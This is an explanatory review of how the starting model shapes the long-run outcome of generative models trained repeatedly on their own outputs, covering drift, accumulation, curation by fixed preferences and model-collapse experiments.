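# How the starting model shapes the long-run outcome of repeated training on model-generated data

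## What is a self-consuming loop, and what does it mean for its outcome to depend on its start?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new text, images or other data of the same kind. In a self-consuming loop, each generation of such a model learns wholly or partly from the outputs of earlier generations. The first model produces some outputs often, some rarely and some never. After many rounds, these tendencies may have disappeared, or they may still determine what the latest model produces. Which happens depends mainly on whether anyone selects among the outputs and whether outside data keep coming in.

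Such loops arise both by accident and by design. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, describe an internet full of synthetic data that developers harvest to train further models. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, report that training data increasingly contain the outputs of a model's own earlier versions. Both groups state this as background to a theoretical argument and do not measure it. Reuse is deliberate in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where automatic checks grade a model's attempts at a task and the attempts that pass become training material. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) counts those attempts as synthetic data even when the questions come from real datasets. Qiao and colleagues also mention hospitals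 and banks, which often turn to synthetic data to keep their models up to standard because privacy rules stop them from pooling their records.

### One generation, step by step

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a round of the loop with Midjourney, an image generator. A user types a prompt, receives four images, and picks one to enlarge to a higher resolution. JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images, includes only the enlarged ones. A developer who trains a new image model on JourneyDB is therefore training it on an older model's outputs that users selected.

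*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) divides the same round into four steps. First, the current model produces K candidates. Second, a human or automatic judge scores each one. Third, one candidate is kept, and a higher score makes a candidate more likely to be kept. Fourth, the next model trains on many outputs kept in this way, with or without data from elsewhere. The selection step is called curation, and a loop without it trains on whatever the model produces.

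The score of an output x is its reward, r(x). Most of the theory uses Luce's choice rule, which for two candidates is the Bradley–Terry model familiar from work on human preferences:

probability of keeping x_k = e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K))

An output whose weight e^r is 2 thus beats one whose weight is 1 two times in three. Write p_t for the output distribution after t rounds, meaning the probability that the model of generation t gives to each possible output, and p_0 for that of the starting model. If q_t is the distribution of the outputs that the judge keeps in round t, then the new model is

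p_t(x) = alpha · p_ref(x) + (1 − alpha) · q_t(x)

Here p_ref is a fixed source of reference data, often real data, and alpha is its share of every training set. Ferbach and colleagues instead use a parameter lambda, where alpha = 1/(1 + lambda), and Wei and colleagues use the synthetic share, 1 − alpha.

The equation assumes that each model reproduces its training distribution exactly. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption and notes that it leaves out optimisation error, noise and the forgetting that occurs in practical training. Results that rest on this assumption describe only the effects of the selection and mixing rules, and a real training run may add others.

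Loops also differ in how long they keep old data. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic batch. Under accumulation, it trains on the original real data and every synthetic batch since. Qiao and colleagues list a variant that needs less compute, in which each generation trains on a fixed-size sample from the accumulated pool. Researchers have mostly compared these schemes for their effect on model collapse. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarizes model collapse as a loss of rare outputs followed by a decline in quality.

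Accumulating data and mixing in reference data both keep the original data in the training set, but accumulation shrinks their share each round. With batches of equal size, the original data make up half of the accumulated pool after one round and a tenth after nine, and their share keeps falling towards zero. Reference data mixed in with alpha = 0.1 make up a tenth of the training set in every round.

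In some loops, each generation passes only data to the next. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) studies loops in which every generation trains from scratch, so the first model can influence later ones only through the data. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), each generation continues the training of the last, so the weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) pass on too. A later model may then differ from the first merely because it has had more training. To account for this, the experiment includes a control lineage that starts from the same model and uses the same procedure and the same amount of text, but trains on fresh real text in every generation.

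The judge can change along with the model. Wei and colleagues represent users' preferences as a direction in a space of features such as tone or topic, and after each round they shift it partway towards the average features of the new model's outputs. The state of their loop therefore consists of a model and a set of preferences, each with a starting value.

### A running example and some vocabulary

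An example with three outputs, A, B and C, is enough to compare most of the loops in the literature. A and B might be two phrasings of an answer that raters like equally well, and C might be a clumsier phrasing.

| Output | Reward weight e^r | Start 1 | Start 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Start 1 favours A over B by three to one, and Start 2 reverses those odds. Both starts give a total probability of 0.8 to these two best outputs and have an average weight of 1.8, so they are equally good by the judge's standard. If a loop ends in different places from these two starts, the cause cannot be a difference in quality by that standard.

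A model's support is the set of outputs it gives a probability above zero. Start 1 and Start 2 have the same support (A, B and C), while a model with shares 0.7, 0.3 and 0 has only A and B in its support.

A fixed point is a distribution that the loop maps to itself. With curation and no outside data, a model that produces only A is a fixed point, because every candidate is then an A and the judge's choice makes no difference. A loop can have many fixed points, and it may reach different ones from different starts.

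A fixed point's basin of attraction is the set of starting conditions from which a loop ends at that point. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) gives an example from outside self-training, in a model of how a person's skill and reliance on AI affect each other. A boundary separates starting conditions that lead to lasting skill from those that lead to low skill. With all parameters held equal, a small change that crosses this boundary changes the long-run outcome. Some guarantees about self-consuming loops also hold only for certain starting models. The stability proof in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) requires both enough real data in the training mix and a first model that already approximates the real data well.

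An update that is a contraction cannot have separate basins, because it brings any two distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor. The distance used here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Start 1 and Start 2 are 0.4 apart. An update that moves every distribution halfway towards one common target shrinks that distance to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. A contraction can have only one fixed point, since two fixed points would both stay where they are and the distance between them would not shrink.

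### Three senses of path dependence

Dependence on the starting model is one form of path dependence, a term that economists and political scientists have used loosely for decades. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that it has come to mean little more than that history matters, and he uses models of coloured balls in an urn to distinguish its meanings. An analysis of self-consuming loops should distinguish between the starting model, chance events in early generations, and the order of interventions.

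Dependence on the starting model, in the strict sense, does not require randomness. If every generation trained on an unlimited sample, the loop would be deterministic, and p_0 alone would determine its end state. Page calls the corresponding property of deterministic systems sensitivity to initial conditions and warns against confusing it with the influence of early random events.

Chance can lead to different outcomes from the same start. In the Polya process, one of Page's examples, an urn holds one maroon and one brown ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of maroon eventually settles down, but it can settle at any value, even though the urn always starts the same. In a self-consuming loop, the randomness comes from sampling a finite training set, and the resulting random change in output shares is known as drift. If a generation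 trains on ten unselected outputs of Start 1, the probability that all ten miss C is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11 percent. If that happens, a model that copies its data exactly will never produce C again unless C comes in from outside. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) shows that a model trained only on its own samples ends up producing a single output, and which one it is depends on chance.

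The order of interventions in a training loop can also affect the outcome. This differs from the Polya urn, where three maroon draws followed by a brown one leave the same balls in the urn as a brown draw followed by three maroon ones. Suppose a developer removes every A from the training set in one round and mixes in outside data containing A in another, and all later rounds use only the model's own outputs. If the removal comes first, the outside data bring A back, but if it comes second, A does not return.

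*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, contains a similar list for single training runs. It includes differences between runs with different random seeds, the effect of early interventions and the order in which a network learns its features. The grouping rests on the unproven hypothesis that these tend to occur together. There is little reason to assume this of self-consuming loops. A loop with unlimited samples has no randomness but may still have several end states, and a loop with small samples can end differently in two runs from the same starting model.

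### The test for dependence on the starting model

Falahati and colleagues call the formal condition Initial Distribution Independence, and use it in an impossibility theorem about loops steered by two parties with different preferences. A loop meets the condition if, under the same rules, any two starting distributions that give positive probability to every possible output lead to the same limit. One pair with different limits therefore proves that the outcome depends on the start. Proving independence takes a general argument, usually a contraction, however many trials agree.

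The requirement of equal support excludes a trivial case. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop without outside data, curation multiplies the probability of each output by some factor, so a model that starts with zero probability of producing B can never acquire it. Comparing that model with one that does produce B would show only this obvious dependence on the start.

"The same rules" needs a more careful definition. Zhao and colleagues point out that the reference data may come from the starting model itself, so that p_ref = p_0. Swapping the starting model then also swaps the reference data, which alone might account for a difference in the limits. A clean test therefore holds the reference data fixed, along with the judge's initial preferences if the judge changes over time. When training sets are small, drift could separate two single runs even from the same start, so the test must compare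 the spread of end states over many runs from Start 1 with the spread over many runs from Start 2.

Page distinguishes processes in which history affects the outcome of a given period from those in which it affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. Only the latter corresponds to dependence in the limit. In his balancing process, history has only the first kind of effect. The process is the Polya urn, except that the added ball has the opposite colour to the one drawn. Early draws alter the odds of the next few, but the urn always returns towards an even split. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* makes much the same distinction, between processes in which early conditions continue to matter and those in which recent history matters.

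Page also cites the Ergodic Theorem. If a process has finitely many states, its transition rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other, then it has the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. A closed loop with finite samples fails the last condition, because a model that has lost C cannot return to the states in which it had C. Outside data that contain C can make that return possible.

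Even when the effect of the starting model eventually disappears, it may take a long time to do so. If each generation halves the distance between the two loops, the initial gap of 0.4 falls to 0.0004 after ten generations. If each generation removes only one percent of the distance, the gap is still 0.36 after ten generations and about 0.15 after a hundred. An experimenter who stopped at generation ten would see two clearly different models and could easily report a permanent effect of the start, although both loops have the same limit. To tell a permanent effect from a slowly fading one, an experimenter has to track the distance from one generation to the next and see whether it levels off above zero or keeps shrinking.

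## How much of the starting model survives when nothing selects among the outputs?

In a loop with no selection and no outside data, the starting model determines the probability of each possible end state, but which one a given run reaches is random. With unlimited samples, each generation would copy the last exactly, so p_t would equal p_0 for every t, and every distribution would be a fixed point. Real training sets are finite, so each generation introduces sampling errors that the next one copies.

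### Why the starting shares become the odds of winning

Suppose that each generation draws n outputs from the current model, discards all older data, and gives every output a new probability equal to its share of the n draws. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, analyse this count-based learner as the simplest case of their theory. If A's current probability is p, the draws contain np copies of A on average, so A's new probability is on average p again:

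E[p_(t+1)(x) | p_t] = p_t(x)

This probability is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value. In any single generation, the new probability differs from p by a random error with variance p(1 − p)/n. Later generations don't correct these errors, because each one samples only from the most recent probability.

This learner never regains a lost output, so probabilities of zero and one are permanent. Any probability in between keeps changing until only one output is left. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* proves this using the theorem that a bounded martingale converges in almost every run, and the proof covers continuous outputs as well as short lists like A, B and C. If every generation uses the same number of samples, the loop reaches this end state after finitely many generations.

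A's final probability is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, so its average over many runs is A's chance of winning. The martingale property keeps that average at A's initial probability. Each output therefore wins with a probability equal to its share in the starting model, as Shumailov and colleagues also conclude. From Start 1, A wins with probability 0.6, and B and C with 0.2 each. From Start 2, B wins with probability 0.6, and A and C with 0.2 each.

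These two sets of odds are 0.4 apart in total variation, as far apart as the two starting models, so the loop depends on its start permanently. The sample size n affects how long the loop takes but not the odds. A single run is weak evidence of the dependence, however. A run that ends on A is three times as likely from Start 1 as from Start 2, and a run that ends on C is equally likely from both. If both starts are equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees one finished run can guess the right one at most 70 percent of the time.

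*Context Collapse* (2026) argues for studying model collapse through almost sure convergence, which concerns what happens in nearly every individual run, instead of through expectations. Expectations would miss the collapse in the count-based loop. Every run from Start 1 ends with A's probability at 0 or 1, but the average over many runs is 0.6 in every generation.

The same gap between averages and single runs appears when the outputs are numbers and each generation fits a bell curve to n samples from the last. The fitted mean is again a martingale. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Both can be true because the mean moves in smaller steps as the variance shrinks. In a typical run, the mean settles near its starting value, but in rare runs the variance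 stays large for so long that the mean moves very far, and these runs dominate the expected distance. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) reports that the standard deviation reaches practically zero after roughly n generations.

### Drift, and how long it takes

A common measure of diversity is the probability that two outputs drawn from the model differ, H = 1 − Σ p(x)². For Start 1 it is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56, and for Start 2 it is the same. Two draws from a new model trace back to the same training example with probability 1/n, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they amount to two independent draws from the previous model. Expected diversity therefore falls by a constant factor:

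E[H_t] = H_0 · (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, the loop loses one percent of its remaining diversity each generation and half of its diversity in about 69 generations. With n = 1,000, losing half takes about 693 generations.

Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation of a fixed-size population is a random sample of the last. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that the match with the count-based learner is exact. Each output corresponds to a variant of a gene, and the n training examples correspond to the individuals, so the "population" is a training set, not a group of models. The drift is neutral because no variant has an advantage in being copied. A variant reaches fixation when it has displaced all others. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interpreted earlier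 findings of shrinking diversity in language models as fixation by drift.

The result also holds when the data is not replaced a whole batch at a time. *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) reviews models of language change in which speakers copy remembered phrases, sometimes one by one and sometimes from each other. If copying favours no variant, many of these models lead to the same diffusion equation with a different unit of time. In all of them, every variant but one eventually disappears.

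The starting model also affects when each output disappears. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, approximate the probability that an output with initial share p has vanished by generation τ as

e^(−2np/τ)

Here np is the expected number of copies of the output in the first training set. By this formula, a rare output with 10 expected copies has an even chance of having disappeared after about 29 generations, and one with 100 expected copies has the same chance after about 289. Suresh and colleagues likewise find that the time until a word disappears grows roughly linearly with its count in the original corpus.

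For Start 1 with n = 100, Benati and colleagues' formula gives a mean of about 45 generations until the first loss. The same diffusion approximation gives a mean of about 145 generations until fixation. Start 2 has the same mean times because these formulas depend on the set of shares, not on which output holds which share, so the speed of collapse alone cannot distinguish the two starts.

Benati and colleagues tested their law on a small neural network that learned to predict a sequence moving among 30 states. They retrained the network on 100,000 of its own predictions per generation and repeated the loop with 100 random seeds, for a total of 31,054 training runs. The first state disappeared after 311 generations on average, and the spread of these times closely matched the prediction from the starting distribution. This is direct evidence that the starting distribution governs when the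 first state disappears in at least one trained network. They did not test which state eventually remains.

### Learners that do not copy exactly

Benati and colleagues conclude that in their setting the timing does not depend on the network's architecture. Gilestro compared several kinds of network with the Wright–Fisher prediction and found departures in both directions. Two sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, which is called smoothing, and lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, gave more probability to the most common items and lost diversity faster. When it was trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, the number of image clusters fell from thirty to one within fifteen generations.

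Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding one parameter to the copying step, either a mutation rate for smoothing or a temperature for sharpening. These departures affect the end state as well as the speed. Mutation can bring back a lost output, and Blythe notes that it allows several variants to coexist indefinitely, so the learner's own tendencies help determine where the loop ends. The odds of 0.6 and 0.2 are therefore an exact forecast only for a learner that simply counts outputs, but they give a baseline for comparing results from trained networks.

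Drift can also stop before one output replaces all the others if the sample size grows fast enough from one generation to the next. If generation t uses n_t samples, the expected fraction of diversity that survives is the product of all the factors (1 − 1/n_t). With n_t = 100t², about 98 percent is never lost, so each run settles on shares close to those of the starting model. With n_t = 100t, the product still falls to zero, though extremely slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports a similar effect for bell curves. When the sample size grows somewhat faster than linearly, the chance that the latest model is more accurate than the first hardly changes between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

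### Accumulation as a Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is the simplest model of accumulation. Suppose it starts with 6 balls marked A and 4 marked B. Each draw adds another ball with the same mark as the one drawn. The balls in the urn represent the training data, and each draw represents an output of a model trained on all of them.

The share of A is once more a martingale, so its expected value stays at 0.6. Each new ball moves the share less than the one before, because the urn keeps growing, and the share comes to rest before either mark can disappear. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) points out that the first handful of draws largely fixes the long-run share. The limit follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts, as *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) explains. With starting counts a and b,

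mean = a/(a + b)

variance = ab / ((a + b)² · (a + b + 1))

If the original dataset has 6 examples of A and 4 of B, A's limiting share has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.148, and A ends up behind B in about a quarter of runs. With 60 and 40, the mean is the same, but the standard deviation is 0.049 and A ends up behind in only about 2 percent of runs. The size of the original dataset therefore matters under accumulation, while under replacement only the starting shares affect the odds.

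Real accumulation adds data in whole batches. A developer trains a model on the pool, generates perhaps as many new outputs as there were original examples, adds them all, and only then trains again. Outputs within a batch cannot influence one another, whereas in the urn each new ball immediately alters the odds of the next draw. Batches therefore produce less random movement. When the pool consists of k equal batches, the newest makes up 1/k of it, so its sampling error shifts the pool's shares by only 1/k of that error and adds variance in proportion to 1/k². The total over all generations is finite:

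1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645

The first term is the sampling error in the original data, and all later generations together add about 64 percent to it. The table applies this to a loop with two outputs, where A starts with a share of 0.6.

| Loop | Original data | Mean final share of A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | any number | 0.6 | 0.490 |
| Pólya urn | 6 A, 4 B | 0.6 | 0.148 |
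| Accumulation in batches of 10 | 6 A, 4 B | 0.6 | 0.123 |
| Pólya urn | 60 A, 40 B | 0.6 | 0.049 |
| Accumulation in batches of 100 | 60 A, 40 B | 0.6 | 0.039 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, prove that the same constant limits the error of a large family of statistical models under accumulation, provided the datasets are large. Under replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. Dey and Donoho call it a pleasant surprise that accumulation works, given the shrinking share of original data in the pool. The original data keep their influence because every later batch is a noisy copy of what came before. Accumulation thus avoids collapse by preserving the starting distribution, including its errors as well as its variety.

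### The collapse experiments of 2023 and 2024

The best-known experiments on self-consuming loops measured how much quality or diversity a model loses. These measurements are of little use for determining how the outcome depends on the starting model. For example, diversity is zero whether the final model produces only output A or only output B, but the starting model affects which output remains.

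Shumailov and colleagues, who coined the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then gave the model each 64-token block of that text (a token is a word or part of one), collected its continuations, and trained the next generation on them. They ran every experiment five times with different random seeds. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained for five epochs without original data, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". With ten epochs and a random tenth of the original data in each generation, performance worsened only slightly.

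Models in later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. By generation 9, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

The experiment differs from the count-based loop in several ways. The original text returned in every generation as prompts, and each generation began from the same fine-tuned base model. The generated text came from beam search, which looks for probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it favoured common outputs from the start. The experiment therefore tests degradation in a plausible fine-tuning pipeline, but it cannot show how much of the first model survived through the generated data alone. The mathematical part of the paper does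 describe pure replacement, though a notation error obscured this until *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compares image generators trained from scratch in every generation on synthetic data alone, on synthetic data plus a fixed set of real images, or on synthetic data plus fresh real images each time. With only synthetic data and unbiased sampling, both quality and diversity fell, and after ten generations the handwritten digits from one model were illegible. Tuning the generators to favour typical images kept quality from falling but made diversity fall faster. A fixed set of real images slowed the decline without stopping it. These comparisons vary the data and the sampling rather than the starting model, so they concern degradation. However, the paper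 also finds that, with enough fresh real data, the models converge to the same result whatever the initialization.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and began each generation with a new, untrained network. The error on held-out stories rose under replacement for every model and sampling temperature they tried, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. The pattern was similar for a model of molecular shapes over eight generations. An image model trained on 200,000 faces eventually produced a single type of face under replacement. Accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

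Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained its advantage over replacement. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version of replacement in which the purely synthetic dataset grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, though more slowly. This agrees with the calculation for n_t = 100t above, where linear growth delays the loss of diversity but does not prevent it.

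One of their checks changed the starting model by varying how long the first generation trained, to see whether a poor first model was causing the decline. They found no significant impact, which suggests that degradation under replacement does not depend much on the quality of the first model. The check did not test whether two equally good first models with different tendencies, like Start 1 and Start 2, would lead to different long-run outcomes.

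### The dispute over what "collapse" means

Some of the disagreement about these experiments was over the meaning of "model collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some are based on rising error on real data, but they differ on how large the rise must be. Others are based on lost variance, missing rare outputs, or the appearance of outputs unlike any real data. One is based on additional data improving the model less.

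The same graph could therefore support opposite conclusions. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' loops, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, and read the plateau as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues also examine the OPT-125m experiment, where perplexity rose, fell back, and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model. They argue that OPT-125m had not collapsed by several of the eight definitions.

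They argue that the most alarming scenarios depend on deleting all earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic for the large datasets that developers collect from the web, but they regard the loss of rare data as a serious threat. Later experiments have not overturned the finding that replacing earlier data leads to collapse. *Collapse or Thrive* found it again in bell-curve fitting, another method of density estimation and the fine-tuning of language models.

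Error can stay bounded whether or not the outcome depends on the starting point. In the Pólya urn, the share of A stays bounded, but the starting counts determine the distribution of its final value. In Alemohammad and colleagues' fresh-data loop, quality and diversity also hold steady, and the starting model has no lasting effect.

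## Why does selection by a fixed preference still leave the starting model in the limit?

A judge with fixed preferences increases the share of well-rated outputs in every generation, until almost all outputs have the top rating. If several outputs share that rating, the judge favours none of them, so they keep the relative shares that the starting model gave them. Ferbach and colleagues proved this for loops that select outputs but add no outside data. Their proof assumes unlimited samples and models that reproduce their training data exactly.

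### How one round of selection changes the shares

Without reference data, the new model's distribution is simply that of the outputs the judge keeps. To find the new probability of an output x, suppose that x is the first of the K candidates. This happens with probability p_t(x), and x then wins with the probability given by Luce's choice rule. Since x could occupy any of the K places, the total is K times as large:

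p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · H_t(x)

H_t(x) = K · E[ e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_(K−1))) ]

Here E is the average over the K − 1 rivals, which also come from p_t. The factor H_t(x) is above 1 for outputs that gain share and below 1 for outputs that lose it, but it is always less than K. With four candidates, then, no output can more than quadruple its share in one round. An output that starts with a share of one in a million therefore needs at least ten rounds to make up half of what the model produces, however strongly the judge prefers it.

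In a very large pool, the rivals' average weight is practically the same as the average weight under p_t. Call this average W_t. The update then becomes

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / W_t

In the running example, W_0 is 1.8 for both starting models. The first round multiplies the shares of A and B by 2/1.8 and the share of C by 1/1.8, so C falls from 0.2 to 0.111.

### Selection as preference training

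Repeating the large-pool update t times gives

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x))

where the sign ∝ leaves out the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one. The same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to earn a high reward while staying close to the model they began with. The usual objective is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_0)

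Here π is the trained model and π_0 the original one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the derivative to zero for each output, subject to the probabilities adding up to one:

log π(x) = log π_0(x) + r(x)/β + constant

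Taking exponentials gives π(x) ∝ π_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β), which is the formula for the curated loop with β = 1/t. Ten generations of curation in large pools are therefore equivalent to preference training with β = 0.1, and a hundred generations to β = 0.01. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising because a developer who only trains on users' picks never computes a reward or a penalty.

The pull towards p_0 therefore weakens as 1/t, but p_0 does not necessarily drop out of the result. For any two outputs x and y,

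log(p_t(x)/p_t(y)) = log(p_0(x)/p_0(y)) + t · (r(x) − r(y))

The starting odds contribute a constant, and the difference in reward contributes a term that grows with every generation, so any difference eventually outweighs the starting odds. If the rewards are equal, the reward term is zero and only the starting odds remain.

### Outputs with equal reward keep their ratio

The logarithmic formula holds only for very large pools, but the ratio of A to B is conserved for any pool size. H_t(x) depends on the output x only through its reward. A and B have the same reward, so every round multiplies their shares by the same factor, whatever else the model produces. From Start 1, A always remains three times as common as B. With very large pools, the shares change as follows.

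| Generation | Start 1: A, B, C | Start 2: A, B, C | Distance between the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.200, 0.600, 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.222, 0.111 | 0.222, 0.667, 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.744, 0.248, 0.008 | 0.248, 0.744, 0.008 | 0.496 |
| Limit | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.250, 0.750, 0 | 0.500 |

Selection moves the two loops further apart, because A and B split the share that C loses in proportion to their existing shares. But the average reward is the same from both starts in every generation, so a developer who tracked only the reward could not tell that the models differed.

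Smaller pools slow the process. With pools of four candidates, C falls to 0.127 after one generation and 0.016 after five. With pools of two, it falls to 0.147 and 0.035. The limits are the same as in the table.

Ferbach and colleagues' limit theorem generalises the example. Let r* be the highest reward among the outputs that the starting model can produce. The loop converges to p_0 restricted to the outputs with reward r* and rescaled to add up to one:

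p_*(x) = p_0(x) / P_0(r = r*) if r(x) = r*, and 0 otherwise

Since the ratios within the best set never change, the proof only has to show that the set's total probability approaches one. In each round, the average weight rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^r*

where Var is the variance of the weights under the current model. For Start 1 and pools of two, this lower bound is 0.04, and the actual rise is 0.053. The average weight cannot exceed e^r*, so the increases must die out, and the variance must die out with them. The model then produces outputs of practically a single reward level. That level has to be the highest one, because the total probability of the best outputs never decreases from its positive starting value. The KL divergence from p_* to p_t equals minus the logarithm of that total probability, which makes progress easy to measure. In the example with very large pools,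 it falls from 0.22 to 0.008 in five generations.

The theorem requires the starting model to give the best set a probability above zero. With a finite list of outputs, this condition always holds, because r* is by definition a reward that the starting model reaches. A model that could produce only C would have C as its best output and would keep producing it. With continuous outputs, the condition can fail. For example, if the reward peaks at a single image, that image has probability zero, as any exact image does. The average reward still approaches its maximum, but the distribution keeps narrowing around the peak and never settles on a rescaled part of p_0.

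According to Wei and colleagues, a distribution is a fixed point of such a loop under a fixed preference if and only if all outputs in its support have the same reward. In the running example, the fixed points are C alone and every mixture of A and B. C alone is unstable because the odds of any trace of A or B against C double in every large-pool round. The mixtures of A and B form a continuous line from all A to all B, with no separate basins, so even a small change in the starting ratio of A to B changes the final ratio. Moving along the line requires some other influence, such as drift, outside data or a second judge who prefers one of the two.

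### Are ties too rare to matter?

If judges score outputs on a fine scale, exact ties will be uncommon. Suppose that B's weight in the running example is 2.02 instead of 2. B is now the only best output, and both starting models converge to a model that produces only B. More generally, if the best output is unique and every starting model gives it a positive probability, the limit does not depend on p_0. This suggests that the conserved ratio has little practical importance, because even a slight difference in reward keeps it from being conserved.

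Zhao and colleagues prove that the limit is extremely sensitive to the reward. They take the outputs whose reward is just below the best, raise their reward to the old maximum, and slightly lower the reward of the outputs that were previously best. The new limit has no outputs in common with the old one, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible value. In the modified example, reducing B's reward by 0.02 changes the limit from all B to all A.

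Zhao and colleagues describe the limit as unstable under arbitrarily small changes to the reward, but their theorem requires the starting model to give positive probability to outputs whose reward falls short of the best by no more than the size of the change. Such outputs usually exist when rewards vary continuously. In a finite list, there is a smallest gap between unequal rewards, and errors much smaller than that gap cannot reverse their order. C's reward is 0.69 below A's, so an error of 0.01 cannot make C the winner. The exact tie between A and B is more fragile, since any error that separates them removes one of them from the limit. Zhao and colleagues also show that mixing in enough reference data restores stability.

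This sensitivity also weakens the objection about ties. If an unnoticeable difference in reward decides the limit, the limit may be a poor guide to what happens over any number of generations a developer would run. With a reward gap of 0.01, the better output wins 50.25 percent of direct comparisons, and the odds between the two outputs change by only about one percent per generation, even in very large pools. The table shows how long the better output takes to reach even odds.

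| Reward gap | Wins in direct comparisons | Generations from odds of 1:3 | Generations from odds of one to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 110 | about 1,380 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 11 | about 138 |
| 0.69 | 66.7% | about 2 | about 20 |

If A and B are the only outputs and their rewards differ by 0.01, moving from odds of 1:3 to even takes longer in small pools: about 146 generations with four candidates and about 220 with two. Even in very large pools, ten generations reduce the lower-reward output's 3:1 lead only to 2.71:1. A near-tie therefore behaves like an exact tie as long as the reward gap multiplied by the number of generations is small. With a gap of 0.69, the starting model loses its influence over the ratio within a few generations.

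The best output may also lose because samples are finite. Suppose the starting model gives every output some probability, but gives the best one only a one-in-a-million chance. A first batch of 10,000 outputs then has about a 1 percent chance of including it. In the other 99 percent of runs, the judge cannot choose it, and a learner that simply counts outputs will never produce it again. The loop then converges on the best of the remaining outputs.

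Drift also affects exact ties. The judge is neutral between A and B, so again their chances of taking over follow their starting shares. In a count-based loop with batches large enough that C disappears first, A takes over with probability about 0.75 from Start 1 and about 0.25 from Start 2.

### When raters disagree

Real raters do not all apply the same reward. Zhao and colleagues add a random disturbance to each candidate's reward, which can represent both differences between people and one person's inconsistency. If the disturbance has the same distribution for every output, the loop reaches the same limit as it would without the disturbance, for any pool size. Zhao and colleagues had to prove this differently because Ferbach and colleagues' lower bound on each round's improvement no longer holds.

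For very large pools, Zhao and colleagues also allow raters to agree more about some outputs than others. The limit is then p_0 restricted to the outputs with the highest average weight, where an output's average weight is the average of e^r over the raters' noisy rewards r.

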